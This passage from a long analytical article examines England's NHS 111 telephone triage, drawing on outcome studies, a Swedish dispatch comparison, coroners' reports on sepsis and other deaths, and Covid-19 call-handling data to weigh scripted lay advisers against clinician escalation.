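- a drug, medical procedure or medical term that complicates the assessment
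- information that is incomplete, ambiguous or hard to interpret
- several symptoms, when the caller cannot say which is the main one
- anything else that takes the adviser to the limits of her knowledge

Advisers learn the rule for transferring difficult calls to a clinician as "If in doubt, shout." An exception applies when a caller has several symptoms and one could threaten breathing, circulation or consciousness. The adviser then treats that symptom as the main one and continues with the script, because an ambulance can be sent through it without waiting for a clinician.

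The last item on the list is deliberately vague. Worwood (2019), then deputy clinical director of NHS Pathways, explained why Pathways did not use a closed list in an earlier letter to a coroner, *Inquest into the death of Jennifer Mary Withey*. Advisers find different calls hard, he wrote, and a complete list might encourage them to struggle on with a difficult call because it was "not on the list". The early-exit screen therefore includes the option "other".

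Advisers can also type a note into a free-text box for whoever deals with the patient next. The note does not change the recommended urgency, so recording a concern there does not escalate the call. Worwood argued that a note could contradict the scripted answers, that a lay adviser could not resolve such a conflict, and that lay advisers lack the knowledge to describe symptoms accurately.

### How often clinicians changed the urgency

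Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, examined calls that clinicians at urgent care services handled between April 2019 and October 2020. For 98,946 calls, the records included both the urgency level from NHS Pathways and the level the clinician chose. The clinicians, mostly nurses, largely started the assessment again, using their own training and a different scripted program called Odyssey, rather than correcting the NHS Pathways result.

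Clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of calls, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15%. Of the 36,424 callers whom NHS Pathways had assigned a one-hour level, clinicians lowered the urgency for 92%, and they moved 17% to self-care. They also decided that 9% of the callers with a same-day level needed care within two hours or an emergency response. They were most likely to raise the urgency for chest pain and breathlessness.

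The 74% probably overstates how often the clinicians disagreed with the script. A first-stage level may only set a time limit for speaking to somebody, which the clinician's call meets. If the script's instruction is "speak to a clinician within an hour" and the clinician then recommends rest and fluids, the records show a steep downgrade, although both recommendations may have been right.

### Both ratings against hospital records

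*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked the same calls to hospital records to find out whose ratings were better. Within 24 hours of the clinician's assessment, 18,769 of the patients had gone to an emergency department and 7,931 had been admitted to hospital, with some patients in both groups. The table combines the figures from both papers.

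| | Lay advisers with NHS Pathways | Clinicians with Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| **Care within two hours** | | |
| Share of all callers | 71.2% | 20.2% |
| Share of emergency department patients | 77.9% | 49.0% |
| Share of admitted patients | 82.0% | 45.3% |
| **Care within six hours** | | |
| Share of all callers | 87.2% | 58.5% |
| Share of emergency department patients | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Share of admitted patients | 94.1% | 81.5% |

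The lay advisers' ratings had higher sensitivity at both time limits, mostly because the advisers rated so many callers as urgent. Using the script, they rated 71% of callers as urgent, and this group included 82% of the later admissions. A random 71% of callers would have included about 71% of them. The clinicians rated 20% of callers as urgent, and this group included 45% of the later admissions, more than twice the share expected from a random 20%.

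A fairer comparison holds sensitivity constant. The script's two-hour group and the clinicians' six-hour group each contained about 82% of the admitted patients, but the clinicians' group included only 58.5% of callers, compared with 71.2% for the script's. The clinicians were therefore better at telling who was ill, as well as less cautious.

The clinicians were less cautious than NHS Pathways and gave low-urgency ratings to more of the very urgent patients. Emergency department staff rated 3,003 of the patients as needing very urgent or immediate care. NHS Pathways had rated 159 of them as less urgent than six hours, and the clinicians rated 493 that way. But the clinicians put about 41,000 callers in this low-urgency group, compared with about 13,000 under NHS Pathways, so about one in 80 callers in both groups was a very urgent case. For each additional very urgent patient they rated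 low, the clinicians gave about 85 fewer urgent ratings. This tradeoff looks reasonable by the standard that Manten and colleagues cited for heart attacks, which accepts at most 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per case, well below 85.

These figures make the clinicians look somewhat better than they were, because patients acted on the clinicians' advice and not on the script's. A patient whom a nurse sends to hospital usually goes, which makes her high rating look correct. A patient told to stay at home may do so even if he is seriously ill, and the nurse's mistake then never appears in the hospital records. The data also understate the script's accuracy, because NHS 111 sends about a quarter of its callers straight to emergency care, so the script's clearest successes never reached these clinicians. The company behind Odyssey helped to fund both studies and employs one of their authors, though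 it had no role in the analysis.

Clinicians at the second stage were also inconsistent, even though they used the same program. In the 2023 study, the clinician who rang back was the strongest predictor of whether a caller got an urgent level. The middle half of clinicians rated between 38% and 70% of calls urgent. In the hospital data, Sexton and colleagues found that the odds of giving a low urgency to someone who was then admitted to hospital differed about 16-fold between clinicians near the two ends of the range. Those odds were also higher after midnight and in calls shorter than five minutes, in which the clinician may have skipped some of Odyssey's questions.

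### Swedish dispatchers who asked a nurse

A Swedish study seems at first to contradict the English results. Dispatchers on Sweden's emergency number have 14 weeks of training and use a criteria-based script. They can ask a nurse for help, who joins the call or advises by chat and becomes responsible for the priority. In *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues (2022) compared 23,723 calls that dispatchers handled alone in 2015 with 1,302 in which a nurse took part. They judged each priority against the ambulance crew's assessment of the patient on arrival.

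| | Dispatcher alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Same priority as the crew's | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Overtriage | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Undertriage | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Sensitivity for the most urgent patients | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Specificity for the most urgent patients | 67.3% | 84.8% |

This does not prove that the nurses made things worse. The dispatchers chose which calls to share, with no set criteria, and presumably shared the confusing ones. Nobody recorded what priority the dispatchers would have given those calls without a nurse. The study also left out every call that ended without an ambulance, so it did not count cases where a nurse correctly decided that a patient did not need one.

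The published counts suggest that the nurses were about as good as the dispatchers at telling urgent patients from others. The odds of getting the top priority were about 2.4 times as high for the most urgent patients as for the rest when a nurse took part, and 2.5 times when the dispatcher worked alone. But the nurses used the top priority less readily. Calls with a nurse got it 20% of the time, although crews thought 33% of those patients needed it. Dispatchers working alone gave it to 42% of their patients, close to the 45% who crews thought needed it.

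Clinicians in both countries seem to give calls a high urgency rating less often than lay staff do. Clinicians in England had many unnecessarily urgent ratings to lower, while those in Sweden had far fewer. An adviser who transfers a call to a clinician because she is worried about the patient may therefore not make an urgent response more likely.

### Noticing doubt instead of resolving it

The English design requires less of a lay adviser than an override would. In the call about the man with the tight chest, she would only have to notice that she didn't know whether stopping on the stairs pointed to his heart. Grove and Meehl's warning about mistaken hunches also matters less here, because a wrong hunch that leads to a second opinion uses some of a clinician's time rather than an ambulance.

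If each assessment takes ten minutes, clinicians spend about 3,600 hours a day on the current 21,500 assessments. Escalating one more caller in every hundred would add about 480 assessments, or 80 hours of work, a day.

The design also fails unnoticed when the adviser has no doubt. Software could count "not sure" answers, but someone must first recognise that an answer is ambiguous, and the script pushes advisers to settle ambiguities. Unclear information is a reason to escalate, but in Morgan and Muskett's study an adviser pressed a caller about minor chest pain and then entered a yes, which left nothing unclear in the record.

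Callers may also get little chance to mention something that would raise a doubt. For *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage* (2025), Sexton, Dale and colleagues interviewed 25 patients and carers, 18 of them in England. Many found the lay advisers' questioning rigid, and one man described it as "Now, next question. Tap, tap, tap." Another praised a nurse for leaving silences that he could fill, because what people say in them can hold clues. Everyone interviewed had spoken to a clinician, so the study doesn't cover callers whose advisers never passed them on.

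Neither study of call records can show how many callers should have reached a clinician, because both cover only those who did. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier research on adults whom NHS 111 had advised to look after themselves, which found that 11% went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Most of those who went had urgent needs. Some may have got worse after the call, but others may have been atypical cases that nobody recognised.

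NHS England does require some checks that don't depend on the adviser's doubts. Under *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26*, which apply from April 2026, clinicians should intervene in at least 95% of calls for which the script recommends one of the two less urgent categories of ambulance. They do this to confirm that the patient needs an ambulance, so the checks mainly catch overtriage. None of the six indicators requires a clinician to review calls in which the script recommends self-care. Reviewing even a random sample of those calls would show how often advisers miss a reason to escalate.

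### When the clinician lacks the same fact

The decisive fact may not come out even when a caller reaches a clinician. A coroner's report, *Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Lee, 2026), describes the case of Muluembet Yohanes, 53. Surgeons had removed a large tumour from her pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, and the hospital had told her to seek help immediately if she vomited more than once. A week after the operation, her son rang NHS 111 and said she had been vomiting for 48 hours.

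NHS Pathways has no category for brain surgery, so the adviser recorded a "head injury". The mistake raised the patient's priority, and a clinician rang back within an hour. The clinician learned about the operation and the vomiting but advised her to stay at home and keep drinking fluids. Neither the adviser nor the clinician asked what the hospital had told her to watch for.

The next day she had a seizure, probably because her blood sodium had fallen dangerously low, a known complication of the surgery. She died more than three weeks later. Lee could not say whether finding the problem earlier would have saved her.

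The transfer worked as intended here, and the queue was short. But the clinician's greater freedom helped only if the clinician knew to ask about the discharge advice, and no prompt suggested it. An adviser could ask anyone who has recently had surgery one extra question without needing to understand pituitary tumours, and the answer could bring the surgeons' instructions into the call. Lee listed the lack of such a question among her concerns.

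### The wait for a clinician

NHS England tells advisers to seek "immediate" clinical input, and the licence for NHS Pathways requires clinicians to be available at all hours. The same letter acknowledges that local delays happen and that the script cannot allow for them. The escalation rules describe what should happen when there is no delay. A service meets the looser performance standard if 90% of callers hear from a clinician within the agreed time.

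The late calls can include very ill people. Thomas Mallinson was 79 and had diabetes and kidney disease. His wife dialled 999 just before midnight in November 2024. He had been vomiting and had had diarrhoea for four days. According to the coroner's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Shaw, 2025), the call handler told her that an out-of-hours doctor would ring within two hours. She waited up until four, but nobody rang. The night clinicians had a long list of callers to assess while also out treating patients.

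An ambulance took him to hospital the next day, and he died two days later. Shaw found that he would most likely have survived if he had reached hospital in time, though the missed call was one of several failures that week.

Callers would still have to queue if England abolished the lay stage. In Northern Ireland, where a receptionist takes the caller's details and a clinician rings back, nearly everyone waits for a clinician. England's script readers handle more than half of callers without transferring them to a clinician, which should shorten the wait for the rest. Services can also reorder the queue. South East Coast Ambulance Service has introduced software to identify higher-risk patients among those waiting.

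Mallinson's case also exposed a simpler fault. The ambulance service had handed him over to the out-of-hours doctors, and its control room got no alert when the two hours ran out. Until the clinician rings, nobody has decided what to do for a caller whose needs are unclear, so an escalated call needs a deadline after which it returns to someone who can send help.

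## Three deaths after calls that did not fit the script

Recordings let investigators compare what a caller said with what the adviser entered. Coroners and the health service have published such investigations into the deaths of William Mead in 2014, Theo Tuikubulau in 2022 and Oliver Shelley in 2024. All three died of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Sepsis is hard to recognise by phone because it can start like an ordinary illness and kill within hours. In these calls, as in the one about Muluembet Yohanes, NHS Pathways had no proper place for important information.

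### William Mead and the sound of crying

William lived in Cornwall and had just turned one. On a Friday in December 2014, a GP found that he had a temperature of 40°C but saw no reason to send him to hospital. His mother, Melissa, rang NHS 111 at about four the next afternoon because he was vomiting more and seemed unusually tired. The adviser chose the questions for vomiting, and after 14 minutes the script recommended a consultation within six hours. An out-of-hours GP rang at 6.52 p.m., when William was asleep, and advised his parents to let him sleep. The next morning his mother found him not breathing.

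The panel that wrote NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) went through the call question by question.

| Question | What his mother said | What the adviser did |
|---|---|---|
| Is he fighting for every breath? | No, but his breathing was slightly more laboured | Did not ask further |
| Is he limp or floppy? | Not floppy, but limp, and his arm flopped down if she lifted it | Did not ask further |
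| Has he been crying for over an hour? | For 45 minutes, but he was calmer now and "just staring into space" | Entered "no" |
| Does he have abdominal pain? | Nothing that amounted to a yes | Entered "no", which led to the six-hour level |

The script covered the limp arm, since the adviser asked the right question and got an alarming answer. The ambulance service that ran the line taught advisers not to deviate from the questions, but also expected them to probe unclear answers. The panel found that this adviser had probed too little and should have brought in a clinician because the history was so complicated.

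The script did have a gap concerning William's temperature, which had been high for a day and a half but was lower than expected by the time of the call. The panel considered a rapid fall like this a warning sign of sepsis, and the script took no account of it. But adding a question about it might produce many false alarms. William's parents had been giving him paracetamol to bring his temperature down, and in most feverish children a fall after paracetamol means only that the medicine has worked. The panel thought many GPs would not have recognised the sign.

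William could be heard crying throughout the call. The script included a question about how long he had cried but none about what the crying sounded like. The panel thought that a clinician in the adviser's place "might" have recognised a child in distress, and that the out-of-hours GP would "probably" have recognised the cries if he had rung within two hours.

A "yes" to abdominal pain would have produced that two-hour limit, which would have expired at about a quarter past six. The GP rang less than 40 minutes later. It is unclear whether William would still have been crying at six, especially as his mother had already described him as calmer. Clinical training did not guarantee the right decision either, because the GP who examined William on the Friday did not refer him to hospital, and the panel thought the GP should have.

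The GP who rang back had been told that William was in severe pain, although his mother had never said so. The adviser had inferred it and typed it into the notes, then answered "no" to the question about abdominal pain. The GP could not hear the crying that worried the panel.

The panel concluded that NHS Pathways had "limited sensitivity" to warning signs of sepsis and to subtle changes in a child who was getting worse. It also found missed opportunities at four GP appointments and thought William would probably have survived if the services had acted differently at any of these points.

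In NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016), the script's owner accepted the need to review how well it detected sepsis. It announced three changes for young children, starting that May:

- The script would ask whether a severely ill child under five had cold hands or feet.
- A baby under one who seemed cool, cold or clammy would have to go to an emergency department within an hour.
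- Signs of confusion in a child aged one to five would lead to urgent primary care within two hours at the latest.

William was two weeks past his first birthday, so the rule for babies would not have covered him. None of the changes added a question about a sudden fall from a high temperature. The question about cold hands and feet also had an age limit. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths Sebastian Hibberd* (2019) reports a coroner's finding that the script did not include this question for children over five. When a script's owner revises it after each death, the revision may cover patients like the one who died but leave the same gap for others.

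### Theo Tuikubulau and the colour of his lips

Theo was three and also lived in Cornwall. His mother, Kayleigh Kenneford, rang 999 and 111 several times between 5 and 8 July 2022. The ambulance service that answered her 999 calls used MPDS, and the 111 provider used NHS Pathways. According to the coroner's report, *Theo Tuikubulau* (Wiltshire, 2026), she said his lips had turned "a little blue" and he was fighting for every breath. MPDS classed this as category 1, the highest ambulance priority in England, while NHS Pathways classed it as category 2.

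However, the two scripts were applied to different calls. BBC News' *Boy could have reached hospital sooner* reports that the category 1 call came on 6 July and the category 2 call the next day, when Theo had "similar symptoms". This makes the comparison weaker than the Dutch tests, in which actors told each centre the same story. But an ambulance manager who reviewed the 111 call told the inquest that "fighting for breath" would have made it category 1 under MPDS.

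The ambulance took 90 minutes to reach Theo on the evening of 7 July, and he got to hospital shortly after one in the morning. A crew could have reached him in about 33 minutes if the call had been category 1. *Inquest hears child from Torpoint could have arrived at hospital in Plymouth* (Minchin and Freeman, 2025) gives two estimates of when he would then have got to hospital, 11.45 p.m. and 12.10 a.m. The jury heard that he would have survived if he had arrived sooner, according to BBC News' *Missed chances to prevent boy's sepsis death*. The jury concluded that the categorisation of calls, the delays and a hospital hotline contributed to his death. About an hour before the 111 call, a nurse on that hotline had suggested giving Theo sugary drinks.

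NHS England gave three explanations of the difference between the scripts. In September 2025, it told Wiltshire that MPDS treats blue lips as a sign of ineffective breathing if the caller mentions them. NHS Pathways does not ask about them, and they do not trigger category 1. NHS England promised a review. Wiltshire had heard nothing more by January 2026, so she issued her report.

In March, NHS England replied that the review had found no need to change either system, because both would have put a child like Theo in category 1. Wiltshire asked how that could be true. The inquest had heard that both scripts had been used correctly and had still produced different categories.

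The answer came in June, in NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), and it turned on consciousness. An adviser should treat a child under five who drifts in and out of consciousness as unconscious. The providers of both scripts had run a test call about such a child who was also fighting for breath, and both calls came out as category 1. For a child who stays conscious, the scripts still differ:

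| Report about a child under five | MPDS | NHS Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting for breath, drifting in and out of consciousness | Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Fighting for breath, conscious | Category 1 | Category 1 or 2, depending on further questions |
| Turning blue, conscious, mentioned at the start of the call | Category 1 | Blueness does not trigger category 1 |
| Turning blue, conscious, mentioned only later | Category 2 | Blueness does not trigger category 1 |

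The June letter does not resolve the contradiction Wiltshire pointed out. If Theo was drifting in and out of consciousness during the 111 call and the adviser could have established this, the call should have been category 1, and the evidence that it had been triaged correctly was wrong. If he was conscious, the scripts could still give him different priorities today. The last two rows also show that MPDS can give the same fact a different priority depending on when the caller mentions it.

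NHS England argued against sending a category 1 ambulance to everyone with any blueness, because so many patients would qualify that the most seriously ill might wait longer. This is a serious objection and the usual problem with overtriage, but NHS England did not estimate how many extra calls there would be. If a script has no question about blue lips, the call records can't be used to count these patients, so somebody would have to listen to recordings.

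NHS Pathways is also inconsistent in how it treats blue or grey lips. Before formal triage starts, ambulance services listen for phrases that suggest an immediate threat to life, and the list for services using NHS Pathways includes this sign. NHS England therefore already regards it as useful for identifying critically ill patients on 999 calls, but Theo's mother had rung 111.

### Oliver Shelley and the search for a main symptom

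Oliver was 17 and had been well until the early afternoon of 22 July 2024. His parents rang 999 in Surrey at 14:51 and said they feared meningitis. He was vomiting and less conscious than normal, and had a rash that did not fade when pressed. The coroner, Henderson (2026), writes in *Oliver Shelley* that the adviser started NHS Pathways but could not decide which symptom to put first. Six minutes into the call, the adviser sought help and asked whether there was a meningitis pathway.

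There was none. The adviser put Oliver in the queue for a clinician and told his parents to expect a call within 20 minutes. They took him to hospital themselves, arriving at about 15:55. Nobody rang until an hour and 41 minutes after the adviser had promised the call. The ambulance service closed the case after another unsuccessful attempt. Oliver died at 23:30 of meningococcal septicaemia, a bacterial infection of the blood. Doctors had started antibiotics soon after he arrived, and the jury did not find that an ambulance would have saved him.

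Henderson criticised the lack of a sepsis pathway. She wrote that advisers found it hard to triage callers with several possible signs of sepsis, and that a dedicated set of questions would help. It might also lead to a paramedic being sent who could give antibiotics before the patient reached hospital.

NHS England replied that the adviser could have chosen the behaviour change, rash, vomiting or headache pathway. Each contains the rash check for patients too ill for normal activities, and Oliver's answers would have brought a category 2 ambulance. NHS England argued that including sepsis questions in many pathways can catch it even when the caller doesn't suspect it.

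That is a good reason not to rely on a single sepsis pathway, which would help only if somebody thought to open it. But Oliver's parents had mentioned meningitis and described the rash, and the adviser still could not find the questions designed to detect it. All four routes led to an ambulance, but the adviser could not see that when choosing between them. A note on the selection screen telling advisers to choose "rash" whenever a caller mentions meningitis might have been enough, without a new pathway.

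Under the rule for callers with several symptoms, the adviser should have put Oliver's reduced consciousness first, and the ambulance service accepted that the adviser had not handled the call correctly. If NHS England is right about the four pathways, any of them would have got Oliver help sooner than asking for a clinician did. The service has since told staff to involve clinicians earlier when a patient has several symptoms or unclear ones, but this will help only if a clinician is free.

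### What an adviser could have noticed

The three calls went wrong in different ways, which affects whether an adviser can notice the problem in time. When a script lacks a question, as NHS Pathways lacked one about blue lips, the adviser depends on the caller to volunteer the information. Theo's mother did, but if she had not, the adviser would have had no reason to think anything was missing, because the recommendation looks the same on the screen either way. The script's owner can add the question, but must then decide how much weight to give the answer and accept the resulting false alarms.

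An operator may hear a sign of illness that the caller never mentions. This matters most with small children. The coroner quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report Myla Deviren* (2019) observed that they cannot describe their symptoms in a way that suits scripted questions and answers. Theo's grunting breaths were audible on the recording of a 111 call. NHS Pathways covers that sound, because its question about fighting for breath comes with a reminder that a toddler may grunt with every breath. A distressed cry is harder to describe in words that an untrained adviser could apply consistently.

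A script's owner may not regard a missed sound as a failure of the script. Oscar Keenan, a newborn, died of sepsis in June 2024. His breathing was audible when his father rang for help. The script recommended that a GP ring within an hour, and the GP did so and sent him straight to hospital, where he died that day. NHS England agreed with the ambulance service that the breathing sounds and the father's description should have led the adviser to get a clinician immediately, but concluded that the algorithm had "functioned as intended" and needed no changes. The coroner, in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Oscar Keenan*, considered the algorithm ineffective for newborns who were getting worse, particularly those with altered breathing.

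Their disagreement is partly about what counts as the system. NHS England includes the adviser's duty to escalate in the system, so in its view the adviser is responsible for responding to a sound that the script cannot record. This is reasonable if advisers can reliably recognise dangerous breathing, but nobody seems to have measured how well they do it. The service that took Oscar's call has since developed special training on breathing.

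Oliver's adviser, by contrast, knew within minutes that the script did not fit. This problem is the easiest of the three to notice because the adviser gets stuck before the software recommends anything. William's and Theo's advisers completed the questions and got a plausible urgency level, which they had much less reason to doubt.

### Why the deaths do not give a failure rate

Investigations like these start with a death and work backwards. They can prove that a gap exists, and a single recording may be enough. But they leave out the children who recovered after their parents gave similar answers. In Recht's formula, William's death shows that the share of seriously ill children in his group, *q*ₓ, was above zero. To choose the right urgency level for the group, the script's owner needs to know how large that share is.

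Butler's *Robert Hogg* (2015) is a coroner's report on the death of another child. According to an incident report at the inquest, the script was not necessarily picking up very sick children. In its 2015 reply to the coroner's report, NHS Pathways argued that there were no grounds for this criticism and asked for it to be struck from the record. It quoted an internal NHS England document that put the reporting rate at about one serious clinical incident per 250,000 calls answered. A search for incidents involving childhood sepsis had found 12 in more than 12 million calls between March 2013 and May 2014, and most of these incidents were due to operational problems rather than the script.

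At that rate, NHS 111 would now report about 80 serious incidents a year. But the rate is a poor measure of how well the script detects sepsis, because nearly all calls are about something else. A witness at Myla Deviren's inquest estimated that about 20% of calls concerned sick children. That would make 12 incidents in 2.4 million such calls, or one in 200,000, but very few of these children had sepsis either.

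Suppose 1,000 of the children in those 12 million calls had sepsis. If the 12 reported incidents were the only misses, the service missed 1.2% of cases. If staff reported only one miss in ten, it missed 12%. Either way, the rate would be one reported incident per million calls. Nobody has published the number of children with sepsis or the share of misses that staff reported, so we cannot tell from the 2015 figures whether the script was good or poor.

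Reports probably undercount such deaths, partly because somebody first has to connect a death with an earlier call. When William died, the services believed the cause was natural and stopped the serious incident process. They restarted it only after an inquest six months later identified missed opportunities. NHS England acknowledged that the panel would not have found everything that went wrong without his parents' involvement.

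Patients who survive are even easier to miss. If Oliver had recovered after his parents drove him to hospital, the unanswered call might have remained a closed case in the ambulance service's records. Coroners' reports cover only people who died. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 such reports since 2015 that raised concerns about NHS Pathways.

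Reviewing ordinary patients' records finds far more safety incidents than relying on staff to report them. *Patient safety in out-of-hours primary care* describes a record review that found incidents in 2.4% of contacts with out-of-hours GP services. Earlier studies of daytime primary care, most of which relied on reports, had estimated between 0.005% and 0.8%. The setting probably doesn't explain the difference, because two reviews of daytime records found 2.1% and 2.5%. Some of the difference comes from the reviewers' broader definition, which included incidents that harmed nobody, so the 2.4% cannot replace the figure of one serious incident per 250,000 calls.

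More reports alone would not solve the problem. *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care*, a national analysis of incident reports from England and Wales, warns that nobody knows how many incidents actually occurred. It therefore could not compare the safety of different services. A rise in reports might mean that care had become more dangerous or that staff had become more willing to report mistakes.

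To measure how often NHS Pathways misses sepsis in children, researchers would have to start with hospital diagnoses instead of complaints or deaths. They could identify every child treated for sepsis, find those whose parents had rung 111 or 999 in the previous two days, and look up the urgency level each child received. They would also need death records to include children who, like William, died before reaching hospital.

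## The Covid-19 script used on a disease nobody knew

On 5 March 2020 England's health service opened the Covid-19 Response Service, a separate line reached through the 111 number for people who thought they had the virus. Its script had no validated scope. Researchers need outcomes for many callers to measure how often a script misses serious illness, and the disease was so new that nobody had yet compared callers' answers with what happened to them afterwards.

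HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, published the fullest account of the service in 2022, *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*. Officials got the service running in just under a week by activating contracts that private companies had signed in case of an influenza pandemic. The service recruited nearly 6,000 lay advisers.

During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, 2.7 million people used a phone and online questionnaire to find out whether they qualified for antiviral medicine. In March 2020 there was no such medicine for Covid-19, and the questions were needed to identify callers who would need hospital care. "No one thought it wouldn't be flu," the UK Health Security Agency told the investigators. MPDS, the ambulance script, also had pandemic questions dating from swine flu. After these were revised for Covid-19, they identified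 only 17% of the infected patients in a Scottish study, according to an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

### What the new advisers asked

The advisers worked from a paper booklet at first and later from the questionnaire on the NHS website, so a caller got the same result as someone who filled it in at home. They had no training in or access to NHS Pathways. The questions covered coughs, high temperatures and how ill the caller felt. Most people with symptoms were told to stay at home for at least seven days. The script sent callers to a clinician only if they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual daily activities. It had no question about diabetes, heart disease or any other illness.

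The high threshold for referring callers to clinicians allowed the new line to keep answering calls. The ordinary 111 service received about 3 million calls in March 2020 and answered around half of them, whereas the new line answered 92% of its 851,000. Between March and June, its advisers took about 1.28 million calls and passed about 210,000, or one in six, to clinicians. In March the clinicians still could not keep up, and more than a third of the callers waiting for one gave up.

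A question about usual activities is also easy to ask and answer, but it measures how ill a caller is today, and Covid-19 could take a week or more to become dangerous. The caller's other illnesses give some indication of how ill they might become over the next week.

### Dr C's calls

HSSIB examined the cases of four men who died in April 2020 after they or their families had rung 111. One of them, called Dr C in the report, was 45 and had type 2 diabetes. His calls are the best recorded, and two went to the new line.

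He first rang on the morning of 16 March. When he rang again at 11.17 the next morning, he said he had been waiting for a clinician and could not get through. He had been ill for five days, had run a fever overnight and was now short of breath. The adviser asked a few questions but did not work through the booklet as the rules required, then put him on hold for a clinician. Nobody had answered after 20 minutes, so the adviser told him to dial 119, a number for non-clinical advice, which was also not part of the procedure.

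At 11.40 his partner dialled 111 and reached the ordinary service, and a clinician rang back later that day. Dr C said he had diabetes, thought he had coronavirus and had got much worse overnight. He could not sleep because he "couldn't breathe properly". The clinician asked whether he ever had to fight for breath. Dr C replied that his breathing was sometimes laboured but that he wouldn't call it fighting, almost exactly what William Mead's mother had said about her son. The clinician wrote "No difficulties in breathing" and diagnosed a chest infection.

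The clinician had also asked the questions expected at the time, about foreign travel and contact with confirmed cases. But England had no community testing, so hardly anyone could have known of a confirmed case. Dr C did mention that other people from his choir practice had fallen ill. He got an inhaler, antibiotics and advice to call 999 if he had any breathing problems, although he had just described some. His partner called 999 the following evening. Dr C reached hospital two and a half hours later and died on 3 April.

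The missing question about diabetes does not explain what happened to him. The adviser on the new line tried to find him a clinician anyway, and the clinician who eventually rang knew he had diabetes. Asking the question might have given the service a reason to move him up the queue. But HSSIB considered that worsening, laboured breathing would normally call for an emergency response or an urgent examination in person.

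### A missing question and a neglected rule

HSSIB found fault with both services, and the faults need opposite remedies. On the new line, an adviser who followed the script perfectly would give a caller with diabetes the same advice as anybody else. Callers would have been safer if advisers had deferred less to the script and treated any mention of diabetes as a reason to find a clinician. Clinicians walked the call-centre floor to answer advisers' questions, but there were too few of them at busy times.

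On 13 March, NHS Digital released Covid-19 questions for NHS Pathways, the script used in the ordinary service. They included questions about heart disease, lung disease and diabetes, and advisers were supposed to escalate callers who had such conditions. HSSIB concluded that some of these callers never reached a clinician. If their advisers didn't follow the instruction to escalate, they should have deferred to the script, because that instruction was right.

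There is little evidence that advisers skipped it. The family of Vincenzo, a 62-year-old with diabetes, say he got through to the ordinary service on 19 March and an adviser told him to take paracetamol and stay at home, but the ambulance service that ran the line has no record of the conversation. Ali, who was 66 and had diabetes and high blood pressure, rang three times in April. A clinician rang back each time, after 12 hours the first time and six the second. The third time, the script recommended an ambulance, but the clinician decided not to send one, and Ali died later that day. HSSIB asked how many callers with other illnesses had reached a clinician but got no usable figures.

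Three days after the disputed call, Vincenzo spoke to a clinician, who again told him to look after himself at home. All three men with diabetes therefore spoke to a clinician at some point, but this did not save them. The clinicians could not examine anyone, were assessing many people with similar symptoms, and knew that the hospitals were under strain. Escalation protects a caller only if the clinician has somewhere to send him and is willing to send him there.

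The families of Vincenzo and Ali insist that they chose the Covid-19 option on the phone menu, but all their answered calls went to the ordinary service. HSSIB never found out why. The mistake gave them the more thorough script, because only the ordinary service asked about other illnesses.

### What happened to 40,261 callers

Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, linked calls about the disease to hospital and death records. The calls came from 40,261 adults who rang Yorkshire Ambulance Service's ordinary 111 service between 18 March and 29 June 2020. The data exclude calls diverted to a national centre, so the results describe NHS Pathways and not the script of the Covid-19 Response Service. The closest thing to a test of that script is a study by Mansab, Bhatti and Goyal (2021), which used simulated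 cases. HSSIB quotes its conclusion that relying on the NHS online symptom checker alone was likely to delay care for urgent illness.

The Yorkshire study counted a caller as seriously ill if they died or needed organ support, such as a ventilator, within 30 days.

| Urgency after the first call | Died or needed organ support | Did not | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, or assessment within four hours | 890 | 15,035 | 5.6% |
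| Self-care or non-urgent assessment | 310 | 24,025 | 1.3% |

Sensitivity was 74.2% and specificity 61.5%. The service rated only 40% of callers urgent, so the triage was much better than chance.

The 1.3% combines two groups. Of the 12,925 callers the service told to look after themselves, 85 (0.7%) died or needed organ support. Of the 10,510 due a non-urgent Covid-19 assessment, 215 (2.0%) had one of these outcomes. More than two-thirds of the missed cases were therefore people the service had already marked for assessment by a clinician, but not soon enough.

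Some of the 310 may not have been very ill when they rang. Only about a quarter of the serious outcomes came within three days of the first call, and over that period sensitivity was 81.4%. Others may have been so frail that hospital treatment would have helped them little.

High sensitivity would not have guaranteed a lower risk for those left at home. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance*, a companion study of 999 calls, found that 84% of callers got an ambulance, which made sensitivity high (95%) and specificity low (17%). Callers who did not get one still had a 3.5% risk, because people who dialled 999 were much sicker to begin with.

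### Diabetes and lung disease

The ordinary script asked about both diabetes and lung disease, but it seems to have given them the wrong weights.

| Yorkshire callers | Number | Died or needed organ support | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | 4,245 | 275 | 6.5% |
| With chronic lung disease | 10,315 | 320 | 3.1% |
| All callers | 40,261 | 1,200 | 3.0% |

These raw figures don't account for age, but the pattern remains after adjustment. Callers with diabetes had 62% higher odds of a serious outcome. Among callers who had such an outcome, those with diabetes also had 66% higher odds of having been given a low urgency on the first call. Callers with lung disease, by contrast, had 31% higher odds of a false alarm. Marincowitz and colleagues point out that early clinical guidelines drew on influenza epidemics, which made lung disease look more important than it was and diabetes less important.

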